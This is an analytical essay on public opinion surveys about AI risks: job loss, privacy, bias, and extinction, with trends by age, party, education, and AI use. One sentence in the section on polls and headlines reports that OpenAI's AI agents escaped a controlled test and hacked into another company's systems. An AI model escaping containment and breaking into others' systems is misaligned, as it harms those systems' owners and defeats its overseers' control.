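When pollsters ask people to rate their concerns about AI, they name each harm. People might be less worried when they meet the same harm in a realistic situation and have to notice it themselves. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared these two cases in a study of 139 people, mostly technology students at one US university. Participants first rated their concern about named risks from 1 to 5, then rated how risky ten uses of AI seemed, without being told which risk each use represented.

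| Risk | Named | Scenario | Use of AI in the scenario |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Privacy | 3.98 | 3.14 | Smart-home assistant that learns habits |
| Misinformation | 3.95 | 3.29 | Personalised news feed |
| Job loss | 3.69 | 2.82 | Automation in manufacturing |
| Psychological effects | 3.63 | 2.38 | Assistant that manages tasks and routines |
| Bias | 3.37 | 3.10 | Platform that ranks job applicants |

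Named risks averaged 3.70 and the scenarios 2.98. Bias dropped least, and its drop could have been due to chance, so it rose from last place among the ten matched risks to fifth, while job loss stayed near the bottom. The German ratings hint at something similar, as "Decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations" had a risk score of 58, 20 points above "prefers certain groups of people". This supports the earlier suggestion that bias ranks low partly because it is hard to picture, although people can object to AI in hiring for other reasons.

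Yu and colleagues conclude that students don't fully apply their knowledge of AI risks to real situations. That may be true, but the scenarios left out the name of the risk and also described useful products, and students rated how risky each product seemed instead of how concerned they were. A smart-home assistant is also a fairly mild example of a threat to privacy, so a student who is terrified of identity theft could reasonably give it a 3.

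Li and colleagues tested more directly whether people notice problems. In August 2025 they gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 short stories about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Many of the stories were based on real incidents. Half of the versions described only what the user wanted to do, and participants wrote what they thought could go wrong. The other half included the failure, and participants judged how likely it was. In one story, a user asks for fun places to visit nearby and gets an address along with a real person's name, email address and phone number.

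Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that start earlier, such as those in how developers collect and use data. Inexperience is unlikely to be the reason, because 93% of participants used generative AI, a far higher share than in the general public. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which found that people considered most chatbot risks unlikely, except unhelpful answers and misinformation.

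Privacy ranks much higher when people rate a list of concerns than when they answer in their own words. This may be partly because people seldom see anyone misusing their data, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are often obvious and easy to remember.

### Which AI people have in mind

When a survey asks about AI in general, people have to decide which kind of AI to think about. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, presents a UK survey that asked about eight specific uses instead. In October and November 2024, NatCen, a British research organisation, interviewed 3,513 people from its randomly recruited panel. For each use, people rated how concerned they were and then ticked any number of specific concerns from a list.

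The table gives the percentages for four of the uses.

| Use of AI | Concerned overall | Job cuts | Personal information shared | Discrimination, or works less well for some groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Driverless cars | 75 | 54 | 29 | 26 |
| Deciding eligibility for welfare | 59 | 45 | 47 | 14 |
| Robotic care assistants | 58 | 53 | 28 | 26 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 39 | 42 | 56 | 15 |

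Worry about job cuts was 25 percentage points higher than worry about the sharing of personal information for both driverless cars and care robots, but 14 points lower for facial recognition. The same people answered the same kind of question in one survey, so neither a different sample nor a change in public opinion can explain the reversal. Worry about jobs also varied less. It ranged from 41% to 54% across the seven uses where people could select it, while worry about shared information ranged from 28% to 56% across the six uses where they could select that.

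If a general question about AI makes one person think of driverless taxis and another think of police cameras, they may rank the concerns differently even if they agree about both technologies. The public's ranking would then depend partly on which uses of AI are most familiar at the time. The order was different again for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The most common concern was that users would lose problem-solving and critical thinking skills (66%), followed by biased content (50%), with job cuts at 42% and less secure personal data at 40%.

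Answers about facial recognition also show that people can recognise a harm without being worried overall. More than half of respondents ticked the sharing of personal information, false accusations, and police relying too much on technology as risks. Yet only 39% were concerned about police use of facial recognition, and 91% thought it was beneficial. Many people evidently saw the risks and thought them worth accepting, which a tick next to "privacy" would not show.

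For bias, it also matters whether the question compares AI with people. 14% thought AI would be more likely than welfare officers to discriminate, while 39% thought it would be less likely. For decisions about loans, the figures were 16% and 44%. Pew's item, "bias in decisions made by AI", made no comparison with people. Someone could tell Pew they were very concerned about biased AI and still prefer its decision to a loan officer's.

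## News, events and change over time

Most people learn from the news, not from experience, about software rejecting job applicants or AI systems resisting human control. It's therefore plausible that people who worry about AI name whatever harm has been in the headlines lately. If they do, reading about one harm should raise worry about it relative to the others, and the ranking of concerns should change when the news does. Experiments can show the short-term effect of reading about a harm, but it is harder to establish whether rankings follow the news over months or years, because few pollsters have repeated a list of concerns in the same words.

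### What headlines about extinction do

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people from the online platform Prolific. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

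Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

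The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

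Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only three effects in the table are clear: both increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm.

Reading about extinction did not lower people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. It may have raised them, by about half to two-thirds as much as it raised ratings for existential harm. This would fit with alarming news raising worry about AI in general as well as about the harm in the story. The gap between the two kinds of harm narrowed by only 0.10 to 0.13 of a point on a five-point scale. In the June experiment, people rated AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and rated immediate harm more likely, whichever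 headlines they had read.

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The June experiment did not reproduce it. The published significance level for June implies a 95% range from about −0.18 to 0.40, which excludes a drop that large. The two experiments differed, though. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, while the June participants rated all of them. A small distraction effect on perceived impact remains possible.

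Participants read the headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts a week or what hundreds of similar stories do over a year. The control group had also been exposed to AI news, since by 2024 there had been more than a year of stories about chatbots. Outside an experiment, people choose what to read. The questions were also about AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of outcomes, and the German ratings showed that such judgments can differ from how people feel about those outcomes.

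Part of the critics' argument would hold even if stories about extinction did not distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these stories might still affect where institutions direct funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

A more useful experiment on the disagreement over job loss and privacy would show some people news about layoffs and others news about data breaches, then ask both groups to rate the same list of harms. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as disruption to work, relationships and mental health, instead of extinction. It aimed to find messages that mobilise the public, and a message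 about jobs can do that without moving job loss above privacy in anyone's ranking.

### One jump, then movement in opposite directions

Pew has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The table shows the percentage who said it does. The figures for all adults and age groups come from McClain and Park. Those for the parties come from Pew Research Center (2025) and, for 2026, Roser.

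| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| Democrats | 31 | – | 46 | – | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | about 45 | – | 59 | – | 50 | 49 |

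Almost all of the rise in concern among all adults came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before Pew's survey that year. By the 2023 survey, the share who were more concerned than excited had grown by 14 points, while the share who felt both equally had fallen by 10 and the share who were more excited had fallen by 5.

The change in Pew's wording after 2021, described earlier, is unlikely to explain much of the jump. If Pew made the change before the 2022 survey, it can hardly have mattered, because the result moved by only one point that year. If Pew made it later, it could have added a little to the jump.

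The timing makes ChatGPT's release a likely cause of the increased worry, but it doesn't show that news coverage was responsible, because the release also let anyone with an internet connection use a chatbot. A teacher who became worried in early 2023 might have read an article about cheating or received suspiciously similar essays from students.

The overall figure has barely changed since 2023 only because opposite changes in different groups have offset each other. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. A sample of nearly 3,500 probably includes at least several hundred people in each of these groups, so changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. News that affected everyone alike could not have produced this pattern, so young and middle-aged people may follow different news, react differently to the same news, or have had different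 experiences with AI.

Other repeated surveys show different trends from Pew's. Gallup (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. While Gallup's figure was low, YouGov's rose. YouGov found that 34% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative in December 2024, 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June 2025. Pew's figure barely changed over a similar period, from 51% in August 2024 to 50% in June 2025.

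Some polls show a sharp rise in worry about AI in early 2025 and others show no change, so the apparent effect of the news in that period depends on the pollster. The questions measure different things, and YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whereas Pew and Gallup recruit at random.

YouGov has continued to ask about AI in its weekly polls for *The Economist*, but with different wording. In March 2026, 47% expected entirely or mostly negative effects on society (YouGov, 2026). That matches the June 2025 figure, but it is weak evidence of a plateau because the March question offered "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose. In May, 51% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects and 25% were optimistic (YouGov, 2026). Pessimism, expected negative effects and concern are closely related, but a trend drawn from these figures would partly reflect changes to the questions.

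### More people expect job losses

The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would make little difference fell by four points and the share who were unsure fell by two. McClain and Park report the largest increase in expected job losses among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. The share rose from 66% to 74% among people aged 30 to 49, from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64, and from 58% to 63% among those over 65. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, about seven in ten Americans also expected AI to cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

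People who expect more job losses don't necessarily become more worried about AI. Among those aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by three percentage points over these two years, while the share more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine. Some may expect to retire before AI affects their work, or may have found AI useful enough to offset their fears about jobs.

Pew asked the jobs question only twice, 22 months apart, so its results cannot show when opinion changed. YouGov's polls suggest that concern about jobs may not have risen steadily. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. About 35% worried about losing their own job or hours in every poll from July 2023 to June 2025. In the last six months of that period, the share expecting AI to harm society grew by 13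 points, so fear for their own jobs doesn't appear to be what made people more negative about AI in early 2025.

News about job cuts and weak hiring may well have mattered later, but that news was mixed. McClain and Park cite a July 2026 article about economists who see AI as a threat to jobs, and a June article in which an investment firm's chief economist said there was no evidence of AI killing jobs. The July article can't have influenced Pew's result, because the survey ended on 28 June. da Costa reports in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* that public anxiety about AI rose from 68% to 73% in Reuters/Ipsos polling as companies cut their workforces. The most recent of those polls questioned 4,531 people, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but timing is the only evidence linking it to layoffs.

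### The parties change places

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the gap at about 15 points in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys. By 2025 the two parties were equally concerned, and in 2026 concern was seven points higher among Democrats. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans, which is another reason Pew's overall figure looks so stable.

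YouGov found a similar reversal on human extinction, almost entirely because liberals became more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who worry rose from 42% of liberals in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll from 18–21 September.

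Both parties lived through the same chatbot launches and layoffs, so those events can't explain why their opinions moved apart. One possible reason is that people worry more about AI when the other party holds the presidency. Republicans were more worried than Democrats under a Democratic president, and this reversed under Donald Trump. The Washington Times (2026) makes this connection, noting that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, before the Trump administration took office and favoured rapid AI development and less regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) also found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

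Some of what people report as worry about AI may therefore be distrust of whoever is in charge of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats' concern rose most, by 15 points, between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, and conservatives' worry about extinction hardly changed after Trump returned to office. Two presidents are also too few to separate the effect of party control from the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

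The reversal seems to have changed how many people in each party worry about AI more than which harm they worry about. Pew's figures for the two parties had converged by late 2025. In Anthropic's survey from that time, job loss was still the most common fear in both parties.

### Polls that follow the headlines

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. The poll also found that 69% had followed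 news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

The three-point rise behind the headline's "new high" may be due to chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin of error on the change between them is about 4.2 points, which is larger than the rise. The incident and the warnings may have increased worry, but these two polls alone aren't enough to show it.

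Pollsters also choose when to ask about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* opens by mentioning that week's warnings about AI. If pollsters ask mainly after alarming news, they will measure public worry at its highest and won't find out how far it falls in quieter months. Public worry can also influence the news, since editors have good reason to publish more stories about harms their readers already fear.

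Changes in worry are somewhat easier to track when a question's wording stays the same. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 20 November, the share was 43% in another poll (YouGov, 2023). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again that June.

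The May statement got enormous coverage, so if big stories about extinction raised worry permanently, November's figure should have been higher than April's. But the open letter may have already raised April's figure, and any effect of the statement could have faded before November. Detecting a temporary rise would require polls every few weeks, scheduled before anyone knew what the news would be.

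Comparisons over time also need the same population. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares surveys that used the exact words of the May 2023 statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Because the surveys sampled different groups, the roughly 30-point gap is not evidence that agreement fell.

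### Does the coverage match the worries?

Risk researchers sometimes describe the news media as "amplification stations", which pass on warnings and magnify them. *The guarded engagement loop* applies this idea to AI and summarises a large study of AI headlines from around the world. Most of the headlines were neutral in tone, and negative ones outnumbered positive ones. About 24% of headlines in the richer countries of the "Global North" were negative. Outlets in the "Global South" put more emphasis on innovation and less on ethics and privacy.

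The tone of news coverage of AI depends heavily on the subject. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, an older study, examined 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, most of them British, and classed 78 as positive, eight as balanced and four as negative. Eight articles fell outside the main topics, in a group that included the use of patient data, and all eight were positive. Yet *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that about half of Americans told Pew in June 2026 that AI would make patients' health information less secure. The countries and years differ too much for a proper comparison, but people can evidently worry about medical privacy without sustained hostile coverage of medical AI.

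Public opinion about extinction doesn't fit well with the idea that news coverage determines how people rank AI risks. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to argue that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes, but their own participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm. People seem to discount some of the most dramatic stories, perhaps because they find them hard to believe.

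Testing whether news coverage changes which harms of AI people worry about most would require monthly counts of stories about layoffs, data breaches, deepfakes and loss of control, alongside monthly surveys that ask about each harm in the same words. If stories about layoffs doubled and only worry about jobs rose afterwards, that would be much stronger evidence that the news affects worry. A single count of negative headlines can't show which harm to expect at the top of the ranking, because it doesn't separate stories by harm.

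### Level and order

Most repeated survey questions about AI measure how worried people are, not how they rank their concerns. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare. It highlights two YouGov series, one on workers' fear that AI will automate their own jobs and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, but neither compares one harm with another.

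Since 2020, Research!America, which campaigns for health research, has repeatedly asked people to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about risks such as job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse. In 2026, 60% of people aged 18 to 24 chose the statement about risks, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. Because that statement combines several risks, the results cannot show whether worry has shifted from privacy to jobs.

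YouGov comes closest to tracking how the ranking of concerns changes. It asked about several harms in the same words in March and June 2025. The table shows the percentage of respondents who were very concerned about each.

| Concern | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 58 | 63 |
| More dependence on technology | 45 | 50 |
| Less human creativity and drive | 44 | 49 |
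| Fewer face-to-face interactions | 41 | 46 |

All four concerns rose by five points, so their order stayed the same. Each rise is within the margin of error for a change between the two polls, which would be nearly six points if the March poll was as precise as the June one. The four rises are not independent evidence, because the same people answered all four questions and a slightly more anxious sample in June would have raised every figure. Whether or not the rises are real, the pattern resembles a change in general worry about AI more than a response to news about any particular harm. YouGov's article singles out concerns that increased, so others may have stayed level or fallen, and their ranking relative to these four may have changed. None of the four is about jobs or privacy, and three months is a short time for a ranking to change.

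News can also affect a ranking by changing which concerns pollsters list. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, use a lot of electricity, and by early 2026 their effect on bills had become a political issue. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves and 24% named blackouts, ahead of job loss at 21%. Pew's 2024 list of seven concerns did not include electricity. Some of these people probably worried about their bills already, but as the experiments with listed problems showed, many would not have mentioned electricity unless the pollster had.

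Anthropic's survey may already contain the data for a better test of how news affects worry about AI. Nearly 52,000 people answered it over 41 days in late 2025, or more than 1,200 a day if the interviews were evenly spread. If a company had announced huge layoffs because of AI halfway through, comparing the week before with the week after would show any change in worry about job loss with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, before weighting. If worry about surveillance and misinformation stayed the same, a change in general worry about AI could not explain the result. People who answer an online survey early often differ from those who answer late, especially when the pollster is filling quotas, so the comparison would have to adjust for who took part each week.

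## Jobs, AI use and past harm: who worries about what

If people worried most about the risks that affect them personally, the ranking of concerns would depend on who was surveyed. Office workers would put job loss first, and people who had lost money to hackers would put privacy first. Researchers have tested this idea more often for jobs than for any other concern, and the results depend a good deal on whether the question is about the respondent's own job or jobs in general.

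### Worry about one's own job

Since 2017 Gallup has asked employed Americans whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% were worried in August 2026, up seven points from a year earlier. The question is about setbacks "happening to you, personally, in the near future", so respondents have little room to answer about other people's jobs.

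The same question covers other setbacks at work, and the table shows the percentage of workers who worried about four of them. The figures up to 2023 come from Gallup (2023) and the later ones from Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a news report in Chinese.

| August | Job obsolete because of technology | Being laid off | Lower wages | Lower benefits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 13 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
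| 2018 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 30 |
| 2019 | 17 | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| 2021 | 15 | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| 2023 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 31 |
| 2025 | 20 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 27 | 24 | 21 | 33 |

Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of up to six points for the 507 workers in the latest poll. If the 2025 sample was about as large, the margin on the change between the two years is roughly seven points, so the latest rise could, just barely, be due to chance. The 14-point rise since 2017 is too large for that. A difference in wording is also unlikely to explain it, because the 2017 question said "obsolete or unnecessary", and that broader wording should have made worry more common in 2017.

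The series is also one of the few in which pollsters have repeated a list of worries in nearly the same words. Of these four worries, obsolescence ranked last in 2017 and 2021 and second in 2026. It also ranked second in 2019, when only two points separated it from wages and layoffs. In 2026 it led layoffs by only three points.

College graduates account for nearly all of the rise since 2021 in workers' worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of graduates who were worried rose from 8% to 20% by 2023, while the share of other workers hardly moved from 24%. By 2026, 29% of graduates and 25% of other workers were worried, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). Chatbots that write and code arrived during this period,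 and graduates do more of that kind of work, so this part of the evidence fits the idea that people worry about risks that affect them directly.

Income fits the pattern less well. In 2023, 36% of workers in households with incomes under $50,000 worried about their jobs becoming obsolete, compared with 17% in households with $100,000 or more. But the poorer group was also far more worried about layoffs (37% against 15%) and shorter hours (38% against 13%). That group had only 80 people, but its higher worry on all three measures suggests that some workers fear technology because their job feels insecure in general.

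### Why 27% is not comparable with 71%

The self–society gap is the difference between worry about oneself and worry about others. Comparing Gallup's 27% with the 71% of adults who told Pew in June 2026 that AI would mean fewer jobs in the country doesn't measure this gap, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Gallup asked workers how worried they were about technology in general in the near future, while Pew asked all adults what they expected from AI over 20 years.

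People can also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting to lose their own, and be neither inconsistent nor unduly optimistic. Suppose that 100 workers all believe AI will eliminate 10 of their 100 jobs. All of them will predict fewer jobs, but each can reasonably think their own will survive, so the two questions would give 100% and perhaps 0%.

A proper measure needs the same people, the same scale and the same period. The German ratings of job loss described earlier came close. Even then, the size of the gap can depend a lot on which answers count as worried. SSRS's *Economic Attitudes Survey Wave 6 Topline*, a June 2026 survey that wasn't about AI, found that 69% of Americans were very or moderately worried about the US job market and 58% about their own finances, a gap of 11 points. When only "very worried" answers are counted, the gap is three points, 23% to 20%.

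On average, people worry more about others than about themselves, but not everyone does. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that workers who care most about status are highly worried about automation of their own job but less worried than others about AI's effects on society.

Even when surveys ask workers about their own prospects, the share who expect harm depends heavily on whether the question is about losing their current job or having fewer opportunities. According to LatestLY, 18% of workers told Gallup in February 2026 that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports that 32% of the 5,273 workers Pew surveyed in October 2024 expected AI at work to mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run.

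### Education: a gap that depends on who has heard of AI at work

Respondents to Anthropic's late 2025 survey could read its question about job loss as referring to their own jobs or other people's. Worry about job loss was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. Anthropic infers that the workers who worry most are those whose work overlaps most with what people ask AI to do.

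Pew's figures make that inference doubtful. Pew didn't put its questions about AI at work to people who had never heard of such a thing, but still counted them in the percentages. Dividing by the share who actually got the question changes the picture:

| Education | Expect fewer opportunities for themselves, of all workers | Had not heard of AI at work | Expect fewer, of those asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
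| Some college or less | 33 | 23 | 43 |
| Bachelor's degree | 35 | 10 | 39 |
| Postgraduate degree | 24 | 6 | 26 |

Among workers who knew about AI at work, the most educated were the least likely to expect harm to their own prospects. The difference by income was larger. Among those asked, about 50% of lower-income workers expected fewer opportunities, compared with 28% of upper-income workers.

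Pew found a similar education gap when it asked workers a broader question about how they feel about future AI in the workplace. Of those with at least a bachelor's degree, 57% were worried, compared with 48% of the rest. But these more educated workers were also more likely to have heard of workplace AI (91% versus 76%), and among workers who had, the share who were worried comes to 63% in both groups. The education gap in Anthropic's survey may also come partly from awareness, since people are unlikely to flag a harm they have never heard about.

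Postgraduates may also be thinking of other people's jobs, so they could worry more than others about job loss in general but less about losing their own. Opinion may have changed since Pew's survey, though. By August 2026, graduates in Gallup's poll were at least as worried about their own jobs as everyone else.

In Anthropic's data, job loss also worried fewer people in households with children (59%) than in households without (66%), although a parent with a mortgage would seem to have more to lose than a retired couple. These households differ in age, AI use and much else, but a personal stake was evidently not enough to make parents the more worried group.

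### Are people who use AI less afraid of it?

Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that using AI could reassure people, either because they learn to work with it instead of competing with it or because they find out how often it fails.

Causation could also run the other way, because people who dislike AI avoid it. Sanders (2026), reporting on Gallup's February poll for the Associated Press, writes that many workers who don't use AI prefer to work without it, object to it on ethical grounds or worry about data privacy. The people who took up AI first also differed from the public to begin with. In late 2025, about 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home, and nearly two-thirds of that group described themselves as early to try new technology, compared with 30% of the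 public.

A third possibility is that the two groups differ in whether they work and what jobs they do. Those who never use AI include many people without jobs, as well as builders and nurses' aides whose view of AI comes from the news.

The other harms in the survey help to choose between these explanations. If learning to use AI at work eased people's fear of losing their jobs, the gap between users and non-users should be larger for job loss than for unrelated harms. But the gap is also 16 points for dependence on AI, which worries 46% of daily work users and 62% of those who never use AI at work. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about all twenty harms. Users therefore seem to worry less about AI in general, which Anthropic thinks is probably due to the outlook of early adopters. Learning could still play some part, since people who find a chatbot useful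 may come to feel better about AI as a whole.

The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether selection or learning explains the gap. Following the same people from before they first use AI would help. Selection explains the gap if future users were already less worried before they started, while learning becomes more likely if their worry falls only afterwards.

An employer could run a better test. An insurance company, for example, could give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its offices in January and to the rest in July, and ask all staff about their worries every month. Because the staff didn't choose the tool and both groups of offices do the same work, neither optimism nor occupation could explain a difference between the groups in spring. If using AI reassures people, worry should fall in the first group from January and in the second from July.

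### Heavy users who fear more

Gallup does follow the same workers over time, and its results point the other way. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* uses four waves of the nationally representative panel, from 2023 to early 2026. In most waves, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say that technology was *very* likely to eliminate their job within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

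This contradicts Anthropic's finding less than it seems to, because Makridis compares frequent users with people who use AI a few times a month or year, while Anthropic compares them with people who don't use it. Makridis also counts only acute fear about one's own job, which 3% to 4% of all workers felt in most survey waves. Frequent users could easily include both more people who are sure they will lose their job and more people who aren't worried at all.

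Pew's survey has a hint of that split. Workers who did at least some of their work with AI were more likely than non-users to expect fewer opportunities for themselves (42% against 30%), but also more likely to expect more (15% against 5%). Again, 21% of the non-users weren't asked the question because they had never heard of workplace AI. Excluding them raises the non-users' figures to 38% and 6%. The gap in pessimism then shrinks to four points, which is within its margin of error of nearly five points, but the gap in optimism is still much too large to be due to chance.

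To study the role of managers, Makridis compares workers in a panel with themselves at an earlier date, which removes the effect of lasting traits such as optimism. Frequent AI use raised the share of workers who feared for their job by 11.1 percentage points less among those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing than among other workers. For feeling respected, the equivalent difference was 6.8 points. Among people who rarely used AI, good management had little effect on this fear.

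As Makridis writes, these comparisons still don't prove that AI use raises fear. An employer about to cut staff may push AI tools and treat people worse in the same few months, which would change workers' AI use, their view of management and their fear. Frightened workers may also start practising with AI to make themselves harder to replace. And Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in finding that managers can solve the problem.

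### How researchers score a job's exposure to AI

People can be personally exposed to AI by using it, or by doing work it could take over even if they never use it. Most researchers measure the second kind of exposure with O\*NET, a database that lists the tasks of around 800 US occupations, according to IBTimes UK. They judge whether a language model could do or help with each task, then score each occupation by the share of its tasks that qualify.

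A paralegal's job might consist of ten tasks that take equal time. If a language model could do eight of them, such as summarising documents and drafting letters, the job's theoretical exposure is 80%. If people hand over only three, according to records of actual AI use, its observed exposure is 30%. Researchers who know how long each task takes can give the longer ones more weight.

Theoretical and observed scores can differ widely. Using a theoretical score by Eloundou and colleagues, Anthropic puts computer and mathematical occupations at 94% and office and administrative work at 90%. Anthropic's own score is based on what people use Claude for, and *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) concludes that real use covers only a fraction of what is feasible. An observed score is closer to what workers may have noticed, but one company's users are not typical of the whole economy, and Claude,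 for instance, is popular with programmers.

Results can depend on which score is used to measure a job's exposure to AI. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared working conditions in 754 occupations and found that jobs more exposed to AI tend to be less dull, dirty and dangerous. After adjusting for physical demands, education, training, experience and wages, the relationship was still statistically distinguishable from zero with one exposure score but not with another. Studies that test whether exposed workers worry more should therefore use more than one score.

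A high exposure score also doesn't mean that a worker has been harmed. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, notes that high earners are often in exposed occupations where AI may well make them more productive instead of replacing them. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment is typically 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. It also finds that the risk for exposed workers began rising before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers after late 2022, but it found some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in those occupations. Most exposed workers who worry are worried about harm that hasn't happened to them yet.

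### Do exposed workers worry more?

Workers in occupations more exposed to AI worry more about it, at least about their own jobs. In *What is Work For?*, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Makridis links Eloundou's scores of occupations' exposure to AI to Gallup's panel and finds that workers in more exposed occupations are more afraid of being displaced. This gap began to widen in early 2026.

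Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that, among Claude users, the share who indicated that AI was replacing their role, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points for every 10 points of observed exposure. Two occupations 50 points apart in exposure would therefore differ by only 6.5 points in this share, on average. That is still a large relative difference, because few people mentioned a threat to their own role. The most exposed quarter mentioned one three times as often as the least exposed quarter.

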